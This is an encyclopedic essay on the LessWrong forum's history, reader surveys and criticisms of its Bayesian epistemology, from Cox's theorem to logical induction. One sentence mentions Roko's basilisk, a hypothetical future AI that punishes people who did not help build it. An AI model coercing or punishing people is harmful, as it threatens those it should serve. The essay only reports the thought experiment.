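# LessWrong in the early 2010s: its approach to rationality and AI risk, and the criticisms of its reasoning

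## The community from 2006 to 2015

LessWrong is an internet forum about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI researcher, started it in February 2009, and within a few years it had become the main meeting place of what its members call the rationalist community. These rationalists cared a good deal about evidence, and their name is unrelated to the rationalism of Descartes, who thought that reason could reach important truths without the senses. They studied probability theory and psychologists' research into cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgement such as overconfidence, and hoped this would help them make fewer mistakes.

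Members used the word "rationality" in two senses. Epistemic rationality means forming true beliefs and holding each with the right degree of confidence. Instrumental rationality means acting so as to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. Someone who wants to lose weight and correctly concludes that a diet is useless, but stays on it anyway, has succeeded epistemically and failed instrumentally. Neither sense requires people to suppress their feelings, and Yudkowsky argued that an emotion can be a rational response to a situation.

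The forum's other subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of human mental work. Yudkowsky expected such a machine to become far more capable than people, with disastrous results unless its builders gave it the right goals. He called a powerful AI whose goals fit human values "Friendly AI", and members called the dangerous kind "unfriendly AI". In 2000 he had co-founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later focused on this problem. Its name refers to the Singularity, futurists' term for a point at which machines overtake human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict.

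### Why one site took up both subjects

Around 2001 Yudkowsky set up SL4, a mailing list and chat channel that drew transhumanists, people who hope that technology will lift human limits such as ageing and death. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong*, he often complained that the people he was arguing with could not think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. He then went largely quiet on the list and worked on AI safety directly, but progress was slower than he wanted. He decided to teach the reasoning skills that AI safety research required until there was a self-sustaining culture that could keep supplying new researchers, and then return to the research.

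Members of the community wrote that unsigned account, and its latest entries describe the forum as of 2016. It is good evidence of how members described their origins, but weaker evidence of what Yudkowsky intended a decade earlier. The outline is still plausible. An argument that a machine nobody has built might destroy humanity is easy to dismiss as science fiction, and Yudkowsky wrote his essays on reasoning partly to help readers think clearly enough to take it seriously. He also hoped that people who learned to think carefully about charity would donate to the Singularity Institute.

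Rationality and AI risk were never really separate subjects on LessWrong, which makes it harder to judge than an ordinary site about critical thinking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote its course in reasoning, already had a conclusion about AI that he hoped readers would reach. That doesn't make the lessons wrong, but readers' agreement with him about AI is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view independently.

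### Overcoming Bias, the Sequences and the new forum

The teaching began in November 2006 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about human rationality written mainly by Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Over the next three years Yudkowsky wrote several hundred essays, which readers called the Sequences because he arranged them in series that build on one another. One series, "How to Actually Change Your Mind", is about how people avoid giving up beliefs. Others cover metaethics (what moral claims mean and whether they can be true) and quantum physics. In 2015 most of the material came out as an e-book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*.

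In *Rat Traps*, Sheon Han described reading the essays as someone who discovered the community in 2015 and never joined it. Han thought that Yudkowsky reasons out loud, one step at a time, and that at his best each idea leads naturally to the next. Han also thought that Yudkowsky's self-taught manner sometimes led him to reinvent what others already knew, with some condescension. Both reactions were common among first-time readers of the Sequences.

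In February 2009 Yudkowsky moved his posts to a new site, LessWrong, as its initial content, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. Some of the first users came from SL4. Anyone could register, write posts and comment. The software resembled Reddit's. Readers voted posts and comments up or down, and each user's "karma" recorded the votes. The site had a Main section for more prominent articles and a Discussion section. According to the LessWrong Wiki, it had more than 15,000 page views a day at its peak.

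Yudkowsky and Hanson had disagreed on Overcoming Bias about how a Singularity would unfold. In the new forum's first survey, which its organiser wrote up in May 2009 as *Survey Results*, 85 of the 114 people with an opinion on the matter preferred Yudkowsky's version and 29 preferred Hanson's.

Many posts had no direct connection with AI. Han recalled small treatises on decision theory and the philosophy of language, illustrated guides to mathematical theorems, essays on social status, and very long pieces on spaced repetition, a technique for memorizing things by reviewing them at growing intervals. Members also wrote up productivity experiments they ran on themselves. Most of the writers had no institutional backing, though some published as though their jobs depended on it. The episode outsiders know best came in July 2010, when Yudkowsky deleted a post by a user named Roko about a future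 AI that punishes people who failed to help build it. The thought experiment is now known as Roko's basilisk.

### Fan fiction, meetups and workshops

LessWrong's most effective recruiting tool was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction serial that Yudkowsky published from 2010 to 2015. In it, Harry has grown up with a scientist as his adoptive father and investigates magic by experiment. The serial directed readers to posts on LessWrong. In the 2011 survey, 18% of respondents had found the forum through it. By 2014 the figure was 25.6%, more than had come through friends and search engines combined. The serial probably attracted different readers than a philosophy department would have. Only one of the 1,090 respondents in 2011 had found the site through a class in school.

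People also started to meet in person, forming local groups in many cities. The share of survey respondents who had attended a meetup rose from 23.4% in 2011 to about 32% in 2014, though most attendees had gone only once or a few times. The San Francisco Bay Area developed the densest group, with shared houses, overlapping friendships and many romantic relationships between members. The community's organisations and much of its money were also there. Technology founders and investors, including Peter Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, donated to institutions connected with the community.

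One of those institutions was the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that opened in 2012 to teach reasoning skills in person. The essays had explained biases to readers, and CFAR's staff wanted to find out whether several days of practice would change people's behavior. Only a small share of the readership attended the workshops; in the 2014 survey, 109 people, or 7.3%, said they had been to one.

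A year after CFAR opened, the Singularity Institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It continued to work on Friendly AI, and Yudkowsky remained its best-known researcher. LessWrong was a forum open to anyone, CFAR ran courses, and MIRI did research and raised money for it. But the three shared a founder or a circle of friends, and donors and readers often treated them as parts of one enterprise.

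Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time help others the most, grew alongside the LessWrong community and took its name in 2011. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% had first heard of the movement through LessWrong. About 28% of respondents in both the 2013 and 2014 LessWrong surveys called themselves effective altruists.

### The writers leave

From about 2013, many of the forum's central members stopped posting. The LessWrong Wiki gives several reasons. The Bay Area community had grown, so conversations that once happened online could happen over dinner. MIRI had enough supporters for Yudkowsky to do research and leave the community-building to others. CFAR developed its techniques mostly offline. Well-known writers wanted their own blogs, where they did not have to consider whether a topic suited LessWrong.

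Katja Grace, Luke Muehlhauser and others had blogs elsewhere, but the most important was Slate Star Codex, which a psychiatrist writing as Scott Alexander launched in 2013. Alexander had been one of LessWrong's most popular authors. His new blog covered medicine, politics, psychology and AI, and it soon drew a good part of the community's attention. In the 2013 survey, 33 respondents had reached LessWrong from Muehlhauser's blog Common Sense Atheism and 20 from Slate Star Codex. In the 2014 survey, the numbers were 21 and 40.

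LessWrong kept its audience for a while after it stopped gaining writers of prominent articles. The 2013 survey had the largest response of the period. The number of respondents who had ever posted in Main, the section for prominent articles, was 102 in 2012, 103 in 2013 and 102 in 2014, although the total number of respondents rose by a quarter between 2012 and 2014. By 2016 new posts had fallen off as well, and the wiki's writers were referring to the site's "golden age" in the past tense. In 2017 a new team began to rebuild the site as LessWrong 2.0.

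### Who the readers were

Most information about ordinary members comes from reader surveys that Scott Alexander organised in 2009 and every year from 2011 to 2014. The post *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott’s original survey* lists the turnout for each, and the table adds the main findings.

| | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 166 | 1,090 | 1,195 | 1,636 | 1,503 |
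| Men | 96.4% | 89% | 89.2% | 88.8% | 87.2% |
| Women | 3% | 8.4% | 10.1% | 9.8% | 11.9% |
| Mean age | 27.2 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 27.4 | 27.7 |
| Highest degree: bachelor's | no figure | 36.7% | 37% | 33.9% | 36.9% |
| Highest degree: master's | no figure | 16.1% | 16.2% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Highest degree: doctorate | no figure | 6% | 6% | 5.5% | 7% |
| Liberal | 38.4% | 34.5% | 36% | 35.5% | 27.7% |
| Libertarian | 45% | 32.3% | 30.3% | 26.7% | 25.2% |
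| Socialist (in 2014, "social democratic") | 12.3% | 26.6% | 27.5% | 30.7% | 38.9% |
| Conservative | 4.3% | 2.8% | 3% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Reader since Overcoming Bias | no figure | 27.7% | 22.4% | 17.4% | 14% |
| Came through the Harry Potter story | no figure | 18% | 22.1% | 24.4% | 25.6% |

*The political shares for 2009 are of the 138 people who gave a usable answer.*

Respondents chose to fill in a long questionnaire after seeing an announcement on the site, so nobody can calculate how much they differed from the readers who ignored it. The surveys also stayed open for different lengths of time, from 23 days in 2012 to 40 in 2013, which slightly inflates the growth between those two years. Many respondents were lurkers, who read the site without writing on it. In 2012 they made up nearly half of the total. Some people whose social lives revolved around the community had never heard of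 the survey, because they went to the meetups and rarely looked at the website.

Year after year, the typical survey respondent was a man in his twenties with a technical background. According to the *2011 Survey Results*, 43.1% were students and 38.3% did not yet have a degree, which may help explain the modest education figures in the table. In the *2014 Survey Results*, practical computing was by far the largest profession, at 31.7%, while only 42 people, or 2.8%, worked in AI. Slightly more than half of the respondents lived in the United States, 86% were white, and four in five were atheists.

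Despite the community's reputation for libertarianism, libertarians were the largest group only in 2009, when the sample was tiny. By 2014 social democrats and liberals made up two thirds of respondents. One member who analysed the 2011 data found that people who had been around longest were the most likely to be libertarian, and guessed that they had come in through Overcoming Bias, which leaned libertarian. The jump for the left in the last column is partly an artefact, because the organisers changed the label "socialist" to "social democratic" without changing the description beneath it, and about eight percentage points of respondents moved over from "liberal".

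Turnover was high. In 2013, only about 40% of respondents had taken the previous year's survey. Members had also read less of the shared texts than outsiders tend to assume. In 2014, 28.4% of respondents had read all or almost all of the Sequences, and 7.1% first learned of them from the survey.

### Who speaks for the community

Many readers had read little of Yudkowsky, so it matters whose views a critic of "LessWrong" is criticising. Scott Alexander objected that critics treat Yudkowsky's opinions as everyone's. They do so partly because Yudkowsky founded the forum, wrote its core texts and co-founded the institute that many of its members supported. There is also a practical reason, which Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) described when answering people who say that their work on AI endangers the world. They found no standard argument to respond to and no single text that unites the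 AI safety community, but they did find a "central figure", so they responded to Yudkowsky's latest book. They were writing about a different and much larger community ten years later, but critics in 2012 faced the same difficulty, since it is easier to quote a named author with several hundred essays than to rebut a crowd of pseudonymous commenters.

The surveys allow a rough check on Alexander's objection, because they included questions on several topics where Yudkowsky had taken a strong public position. He had argued in the Sequences that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is clearly correct. Under this interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. The median respondent gave it a 65% probability in 2009 and 50% in 2014, with very wide disagreement in both years. Yudkowsky also recommended cryonics, the freezing of people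 at death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. In 2014, the median respondent put the chance of success at 10%, and 4.3% of respondents had signed up.

The gap is just as visible on AI. In 2011, 16.5% of respondents chose unfriendly AI as the catastrophe they feared most, behind the 17.8% who chose an engineered pandemic. In 2014 the figures were 16.2% and 20.6%. These numbers probably understate the concern about AI. In the wording of the 2012 questionnaire, respondents had to pick the disaster most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100, and the median respondent in 2011 did not expect a Singularity until 2080. Someone very worried about AI could therefore still have picked a pandemic. Respondents in 2014 were broadly sympathetic to MIRI's mission but had some doubts about the organisation. They rated their agreement with the mission at 3.9 on average on a scale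 from 1 to 5, and MIRI's effectiveness at 3.2. Of those who reported what they gave to MIRI and CFAR in a year, at least three quarters gave nothing.

All of this supports Alexander about the readership as a whole, but the more committed members held views closer to Yudkowsky's. The member who analysed the 2011 data combined karma, time in the community and reading of the Sequences into one measure of attachment for 822 respondents. The more attached people were, the more probability they gave to many-worlds, the sooner they expected the Singularity, and the more likely they were to name unfriendly AI as the greatest danger. They were also more likely to have signed up for cryonics, although they gave it a lower chance of working than newcomers did, which suggests they hadn't simply absorbed a leader's enthusiasms. The organisers of the 2014 survey noticed a similar cluster and called it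 an "Agrees with the Sequences" factor. These results can't show whether the essays persuaded people or whether those who disagreed lost interest and left. I expect some of both happened, and either would make the core members look more unanimous than the wider readership.

Critics can also make the opposite mistake of treating the fringe as representative of everyone. Commentators have linked LessWrong to neoreaction, a movement that rejects democracy, because some neoreactionaries took part in discussions there. Yudkowsky has strongly rejected the movement, and only 29 survey respondents (1.9%) chose the label in 2014. Han saw this as a risk of open membership, since the least appealing followers can end up representing the whole group. Alexander had objected to treating one man's opinions as everyone's, but Han thought some of Alexander's own admirers later turned him into a father figure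 whose approval they craved.

Yudkowsky is therefore primarily responsible for any flaw in the Sequences. Members share responsibility only to the extent that they adopted the flawed argument, and about a quarter of them had read nearly all of the Sequences. MIRI is a separate case because it had staff, publications and a budget, and people could hold it to account for how it used them.

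## Bayes' rule as the standard for belief

Yudkowsky wanted readers to hold each belief with the right degree of confidence, and he used probability theory to define the right degree. On his view, a probability measures how strongly someone believes a claim, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. Frequentists, who hold the main rival view, define probability as how often something happens over many repetitions. For them, a coin has a 50% chance of heads because about half of many tosses come up heads. Nobody can rerun a particular murder or the next hundred years, so a frequentist has no obvious number to give for one suspect's guilt or for an AI catastrophe. Someone who treats probability as degree of belief can give a number for each, and Bayes' rule then specifies how that number should change with new evidence.

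### The screening problem

Yudkowsky taught the rule with a medical puzzle in *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*. Among 40-year-old women who go for routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. A mammogram comes back positive for 80% of the women who have the disease and for 9.6% of those who don't. The reader has to work out how likely it is that a woman who tests positive has cancer. Yudkowsky cited studies in which only about 15% of doctors got this right. Most doctors answered between 70% and 80%.

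Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy women, about 950 also test positive. So about 1,030 women test positive, and only 80 of them, or 7.8%, have cancer. The doctors mixed up the chance of a positive test given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive test, and so they overlooked the large number of healthy women who account for most of the positive results.

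The same calculation in symbols, with H for the hypothesis, E for the evidence, a vertical bar for "given" and ¬ for "not", is Bayes' rule:

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)+P(E\mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}$$

P(H) is the prior, the 1% probability the doctor should assign to H before seeing the test result. The left side of the equation is the posterior, the 7.8% probability she should assign to H afterwards.

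The rule is much easier to use in one's head when it is written in odds. The 1% becomes odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a positive result in a sick woman divided by the chance in a healthy one, which is 80 to 9.6, or 25 to 3. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 25 to 297, which is 7.8% again. If a second, independent test catches 90% of cancers and gives false alarms in 5% of healthy women, its ratio is 18 to 1, and a second positive raises the probability to 60%. Yudkowsky added a third test with a ratio of 7 to 2, and a positive result on that test raises it to 84%. He also borrowed the physicist E. T. Jaynes's suggestion to measure evidence in decibels, which can be added instead of multiplied. The patient starts at −20 decibels, the tests add 9, 13 and 5, and she ends at 7.

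Much of LessWrong's advice about evidence comes from this arithmetic. How strongly a result supports a hypothesis depends on how often the result would occur if the hypothesis were false, so wet grass is poor evidence of rain in a garden with a sprinkler. A test that can raise a belief must also be able to lower it. In the screening example, a negative result lowers the chance of cancer from 1% to about 0.2%, and the average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by how often each result occurs, is exactly 1%. So nobody can reasonably expect, before seeing the evidence, that it will on balance move their belief in a particular direction.

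Yudkowsky thought that Karl Popper's philosophy of science, in which experiments can refute theories but never confirm them, was a special case of Bayes' rule. Suppose a theory gives an observation a chance of one in a million, and the alternatives give it one in a hundred. Making that observation shifts the odds against the theory by a factor of 10,000. A successful prediction rarely shifts the odds that far in a theory's favor, since some other theory may predict the same thing.

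### Bayes in words

Outside textbook problems, people seldom have numbers to put into the formula, and the community's teachers admitted this. The forum's article "What is Bayesianism?" described a mindset with three tenets. The first was that an observation can have many causes, and the second was that how people interpret it depends on what they already know. Only the third mentioned probability. It held that people who want correct beliefs must use the laws of probability to choose between beliefs.

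In *What Bayesianism taught me* (2013), forum member Tyrrell McAllister described how the rule had changed his thinking. He stopped saying that there was "absolutely no evidence" for things he disbelieved. Myths about Zeus, for example, are evidence for Zeus because they would be more likely if Zeus existed, though the evidence is extremely weak. McAllister also stopped treating his atheism as a working hypothesis that he could act on as though it were certain, and tried instead to act on the probability he gave it. He also accepted that failing to find evidence for something is some reason to think it isn't there.

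Several commenters thought the lesson about weak evidence did harm. They argued that people usually give too much weight to anecdotes that support one side of an argument, and that the saying "the plural of anecdote is not data" protects them from this mistake. McAllister replied that he would rather get used to making very small updates than pretend there was no evidence. Another commenter asked what a tiny update would consist of. He put his chance of being struck by lightning at "very very low" and had no figure for it, so he couldn't adjust it by a ten-millionth after reading about a man struck at his desk.

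The commenters had found a weakness in the verbal version of Bayes' rule. It tells people whether to raise or lower their confidence in a belief, but not by how much, and judging the amount was the difficulty in the screening problem. The doctors who answered 75% were right to raise their estimate, but they raised it too much.

### The arguments for a single standard

A person can use Bayesian methods without thinking that Bayes' rule is special. In *Bayes a kinda sorta masterpost*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2017) distinguished weak from strong Bayesianism, a distinction that later critics adopted. Weak Bayesianism holds that Bayesian methods are often the best tools for statistics. Strong Bayesianism holds that they are the only correct way to reason about facts, and that any other method works only to the extent that it imitates them.

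Yudkowsky held the strong view. He thought Bayes' rule limits how much anyone can learn from a piece of evidence, just as thermodynamics limits how much work any engine can get out of a difference in temperature. In *Science Isn't Strict Enough* he complained that science lets researchers believe what they like until an experiment decides the matter, whereas Bayesianism has an "exactly right probability estimate" even before then. He relied on this idea when he argued for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. It is unknown how many ordinary members went this far.

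One argument for the strong view goes back to the physicist Richard Cox, who published it in 1946. Jaynes later retold it as a story about a robot that has to reason sensibly about statements it can't be sure of. The robot gives every statement a plausibility, which is a single number. The plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A. The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of A and that of B once A is known. So far nothing requires the robot to multiply anything. But it can work out "A and B and C" by joining the first two statements and then adding the third, or by joining the last two first, and it had better get the same answer. If F is whatever function it uses to combine two plausibilities, then

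$$F(x,F(y,z))=F(F(x,y),z)$$

Cox showed that a smooth F with this property must be multiplication, perhaps after relabelling the scale. A further step makes the plausibility of "not A" equal to one minus that of A. These are the laws of probability, and Bayes' rule follows from them in a line or two, so any robot that reasons sensibly must follow Bayes' rule.

Ten years before LessWrong opened, the Cornell computer scientist Joseph Halpern found a gap in this argument. The equation above has to hold only for plausibilities that actual statements have. If the robot considers a finite number of statements, the equation applies to finitely many combinations of plausibilities, and F is unconstrained everywhere else. In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999), Halpern built a finite example that meets strong versions of Cox's conditions, with a smooth F, but whose plausibilities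 cannot be relabelled as probabilities.

Paul Snow replied that Cox had known about the problem and had openly assumed that the equation holds for all values. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, accepted the correction but thought it made matters worse, because Cox was then assuming something about plausibility values that no statement has. That assumption and smoothness already give multiplication, without the appealing argument about sensible robots. The one rigorous proof Halpern knew of, by the mathematician Jeff Paris, needs infinitely many statements, with plausibilities in every part of the scale, however small. Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, pointed out that such a theorem doesn't cover even a roll of two dice. They added that Jaynes's own proof is wrong as written, because he insisted on finite sets and Halpern had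 shown that one step needs an infinite one.

Mathematicians can fill this gap. One way is to have the robot also consider a series of irrelevant coin tosses, which supplies the missing plausibilities, though Halpern disliked forcing it to have beliefs about events nobody had asked about. Terenin and Draper proved a version of the theorem that covers the dice by requiring the theory to keep working when the same event happens again. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) reached a similar result by another route. Cox's first requirement, that each plausibility can be expressed by a single number, is harder to defend. It implies that for any two claims, one is at least as believable as the other. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to someone who has no idea whether rain in Lima next Tuesday is more likely than life on Europa, and it gives them no reason to accept the requirement.

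The Dutch book argument, which the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out in detail, is based on betting. Suppose you must name a price for a ticket that pays one dollar if a claim is true, and an opponent may then either buy the ticket from you or make you buy it. If you price a ticket for rain tomorrow at 60 cents and a ticket for no rain at 60 cents, your opponent can make you buy both. You then pay $1.20 for tickets that will return one dollar whatever the weather. De Finetti proved that people avoid such guaranteed losses only if their prices obey the laws of probability.

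The argument assumes that a person must quote a price on everything and take either side of the bet, which no real bookmaker would agree to. It also rules out only inconsistent prices. Someone who prices a suspect's guilt at 99 cents and her innocence at 1 cent is as safe from a guaranteed loss as someone who does the reverse. And the argument applies only to the prices a person holds at one moment, so a defender of Bayes' rule needs a further argument about how those prices should change.

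Neither argument determines which priors to start with. Yudkowsky's essay argues that priors are right or wrong like any other estimate, and that one can check them against reality. For breast cancer, researchers can do this by counting cases. For questions with no cases to count, members who wanted an objective starting point turned to one that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff had proposed in the 1960s. He treated every hypothesis as a computer program that generates predictions, and halved its prior for each extra binary digit in the program. A program ten digits longer than its rival therefore starts out about a thousand times less probable. This is a numerical version of Occam's razor, and Bayes' rule is then used to update the probabilities as data arrive.

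Solomonoff induction assumes that some program can describe the world. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and the choice of language may make a large difference until there is a great deal of data. The biggest problem is that no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because it would have to consider every possible program, including ones that never finish running. McAllister included it in his list but noted that perhaps it didn't belong there, since it goes well beyond Bayes' formula and has several problems of its own.

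Cox and de Finetti give good reasons for anyone who assigns a probability to every claim to keep those probabilities consistent. Their arguments are not enough to establish the strong view that each claim has a correct probability. That probability would depend on the prior, and nobody can calculate the best candidate for an objective prior.

### The Amanda Knox test

In December 2009 a member who wrote as komponisto tried the method on a murder case that was still before the courts. Meredith Kercher, a British student, had died in Perugia, Italy, two years earlier. A court there had just convicted her American flatmate, Amanda Knox, and Knox's boyfriend, Raffaele Sollecito. The police had also arrested Rudy Guédé, whose DNA they had found on and inside the victim's body. Komponisto asked readers to estimate the probability that each of the three was guilty, and to guess how close their estimates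 would be to his.

The average for Knox was 35%. Komponisto gave his own figure as 0.1% in *The Amanda Knox Test*. He argued that an investigator has to start with the physical traces at the scene and work outwards. He said those traces led to Guédé, and once Guédé explained the death, adding a conspiracy with Knox and Sollecito complicated the account without explaining anything more. Much of the talk about Knox concerned her behavior, such as a three-second phone call to Kercher. Komponisto estimated that human intuition about suspicious behavior can at best pick one culprit out of a hundred, while DNA can in principle pick one person out of everybody alive.

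He invoked Bayes throughout but never multiplied any odds. A commenter on the post asked what numerical reasoning could justify odds of a thousand to one, especially when the facts came from a few hours on the internet. Komponisto soon raised his estimate to 1%, or 10% at most, and wrote that failing to consider his own overconfidence had been "pretty stupid". The new estimate was ten to a hundred times the old one, though nothing new had come out about the murder. Another reader, who had thought Knox guilty, looked at the evidence again and decided she was probably innocent. Early in 2010 another member published *Debunking komponisto on Amanda Knox (long)*, which called the post misleading and maintained that Knox had received a fair trial and was guilty.

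The courts took a long time to agree with komponisto. *What Not To Do When Your Roommate Is Murdered In Italy* (Duncan, 2017) recounts that Knox spent four years in prison before she was acquitted and released. She was convicted again in her absence at a second trial, but Italy's Supreme Court exonerated her in 2015.

Members were pleased, and they deserve some credit. They had leaned towards innocence a few days after a court convicted Knox, and komponisto noted that when people changed their estimates after reading one another's comments, they mostly moved in that direction. But by their own rule, the outcome is weak evidence of skill. If the exoneration settles that Knox was innocent, the likelihood ratio between the average member, who had given innocence 65%, and someone who knew nothing and gave it 50% is only 1.3 to 1. Between komponisto, at 99% after his revision, and the average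 member, it is about 1.5 to 1. Both ratios are worth less than two decibels, compared with nine for the mammogram. Komponisto had also picked the case himself because he already felt strongly about it. Only a long series of forecasts could show whether members' percentages were well calibrated. One member posted a mock prayer to Bayes with the line "And there is no calibration in us" in *Amanda Knox*, an October 2011 thread where members looked back at their estimates.

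### Chapman's complaint

David Chapman, a former AI researcher, had planned to write a technical critique of Bayesianism. He decided it would miss the point after watching a video in which Julia Galef, a co-founder of CFAR, explained how Bayes' rule had changed her thinking. On his site Meaningness in 2013, he noted that Galef herself says people can rarely apply the formula. He thought that left only the advice not to be too sure of one's beliefs and to become less sure on meeting contrary evidence, which he considered common sense that the formula doesn't help anyone understand. Chapman strongly favoured teaching probability, but he thought Bayes' rule was a bad place to begin, because students who first learn to picture balls falling into boxes find the rule obvious later. He suspected that the rule had become a religious symbol for many enthusiasts, and his main worry was that it made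 people overconfident by leading them to believe their opinions were mathematically justified.

McAllister wrote his list as an answer to this, and it partly succeeds. The formula has consequences that intelligent people get wrong and that "don't be so sure" doesn't cover: expected evidence should balance out, and a fact that fits a theory perfectly may be no evidence for it. In *On first looking into Chapman's "Pop Bayesianism"*, Scott Alexander defended Bayesianism as a genuine theory of knowledge. He contrasted it with two habits of thought he considered common, demanding certainty before believing anything and concluding that nothing can be known. He described Bayesianism as the modest position that people can model the world successfully without certainty. That position is reasonable, but it is much weaker than the idea that every claim has an exactly right probability, and Chapman could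 have accepted most of it.

The two sides ended up closer than the tone of the argument suggests. *Against bayesianism* preserves the conclusion they reached in the comments, as a participant quoted it years later. They agreed that the valuable part of LessWrong was a set of small practical insights, and that people didn't need the Bayesian framework to understand any of them.

Chapman's only evidence of overconfidence was his impression that Bayesians he met online often seemed sure of unlikely things. Komponisto's first estimate fits that impression, but the rest of the thread counts against it, because the readers' average was much less confident than the post and other members persuaded komponisto to be less confident.

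### Hypotheses nobody has listed

Chapman mostly doubted that ordinary people got anything from the formula, while Nostalgebraist and the AI researcher Richard Ngo criticized Bayes' rule as an ideal. They argued that it redistributes probability only among hypotheses a person already has, and real people have thought of only a few. Physicists could not have had a prior for general relativity before Einstein proposed it. Yudkowsky's own essay makes a related point, that Newton's theory was overturned by one nobody had considered, because people can't consider every possible alternative explanation.

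Nostalgebraist raised a second difficulty, which applies even to ideas people already have. The claim that California will be a US state in 2100 implies that the United States will exist in 2100, so the second claim must be at least as probable as the first. Everybody sees this when they compare the two, but nobody keeps track of all such connections among all the claims they could consider. When asked how likely something is, people come up with a rough feeling. A person may feel that A is very likely, that B is pretty likely, and that "A and B" is also pretty likely. Written as 90%, 75% and 75%, these imply that B can't happen without A, which the person never believed. The person can correct that error, but there will always be others.

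One defender in the discussion of nostalgebraist's post thought ordinary Bayesian updating could handle it. Someone who gave each of the two claims 98%, treating them as independent, and then noticed the connection could rule out the case in which California is a state but the country is gone, and rescale what remains. The probability that California is a state then falls to 97.96%, and the probability that the country exists rises to 99.96%, so the implied claim is now the more probable, as it should be. Nostalgebraist admitted that this was legitimate, then wrote a program to try it on longer chains in which each claim implies the next. When every claim starts at 70%, the last one rises to 95% in a chain of three, 99% in a chain of five and 99.988% in a chain of ten. A person could become almost certain of something just by thinking of enough intermediate steps. The defender answered that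 anyone can be misled by a selective choice of facts and should allow for that possibility. But people can mislead themselves this way without anyone else selecting the facts, since they choose which implications to think about.

MIRI was working on the same difficulty. Probability theory requires a reasoner to know every logical consequence of its beliefs. For example, a perfect reasoner must give a probability of 0 or 1 to the claim that some extremely distant digit of pi is a 7, because logic already settles the answer. Yet any sensible person who hasn't done the calculation would say 10%. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published a method called logical induction that can give probabilities like that 10%. It runs an imaginary market in which computer programs trade on statements, and the price of a statement serves as its probability. It sets prices so that no reasonably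 fast program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. This replaces de Finetti's demand that nobody ever be open to a certain loss with the much weaker demand that nobody be exploitable forever.

Logical induction gives up one of the strong view's central claims. As Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, noted in *Radical Probabilism*, a logical inductor only approximately obeys the laws of probability at any given moment. It obeys them fully only in the limit of endless thought, and there is no guarantee of how close it is after a week. Nostalgebraist doubted that logical induction solved the problem but took the existence of the research as an admission that there was one. That seems right, and it is to MIRI's credit that its own staff did the work. Yudkowsky had never said that people could compute the ideal answer, but the result undermines the idea that a limited reasoner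 should simply follow the unlimited reasoner's standard as closely as time allows.

Defenders resorted to the comparison with thermodynamics. One called strong Bayesianism a strawman and cited a later essay in which Yudkowsky separates tools from laws. A law can be true of every engine even though no engineer builds a perfect one. Nostalgebraist replied that the law applies only to problems already stated in its form, with all the hypotheses and their connections written out. Stating a problem that way takes time and effort, so whether to do it is part of the decision, and the theorem does not cover that choice.

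Ngo made a similar case in *Against strong bayesianism* (2020). A Solomonoff inductor, he wrote, simulates every possible universe and discards those that don't match its observations. He saw this as a different activity from human thinking rather than a better version of it, even though the two would reach the same answers given infinite resources. In a dialogue he wrote to illustrate the problem, Alice sincerely tries to become more like an ideal Bayesian. She proposes to ignore her old evidence, because an ideal Bayesian has already absorbed its own, and to stop testing her ideas with advance predictions, because an ideal Bayesian gains nothing from making them. Since it also considers every hypothesis, she wonders how much time to spend on evil demons. Bob, a Bayesian, keeps telling her to use common sense. Ngo concluded that Bob's advice had relied on common sense from the start, and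 that useful advice such as starting from base rates should be justified on its own merits.

One commenter answered that a book about optics doesn't improve anyone's eyesight, but that someone who knows optics can sometimes work out how their own vision is distorted. Another, while working on a large company's spelling and grammar checker, realised that the code was essentially combining a prior with evidence, and that two numbers in it differed for no reason he could justify. He traced the fault to a test that reused the training data, and fixing it improved the product. A third had spent ten years as a data journalist, a job in which one might expect Bayesian calculation to be useful, and had hardly ever seen it used. These are anecdotes, but they are compatible. The theory helped the programmer because his problem consisted of priors and likelihoods, as the screening problem does and most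 newspaper stories don't.

In *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024) Ngo objected to a more basic assumption, that beliefs are statements that are either true or false. Scientists mostly reason with models, and a model can be wrong and still close to the truth. "The Earth is a sphere" is false, for example, but it would be silly to give it the same probability as "the Earth is flat". He also mocked the practice of counting scientific progress in bits, where one bit of evidence rules out half the possibilities. If every physicist with a doctorate had contributed a single bit towards a theory of quantum gravity, physics would have had one long ago, but in his view the hard part is building a theory worth testing. Ngo thought that people who see beliefs as numbers to update can become very confident about subjects such as superintelligence, for which nobody has a detailed model. He still accepted Bayesianism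 for the special case in which someone has already listed all the hypotheses and exactly one of them is true.

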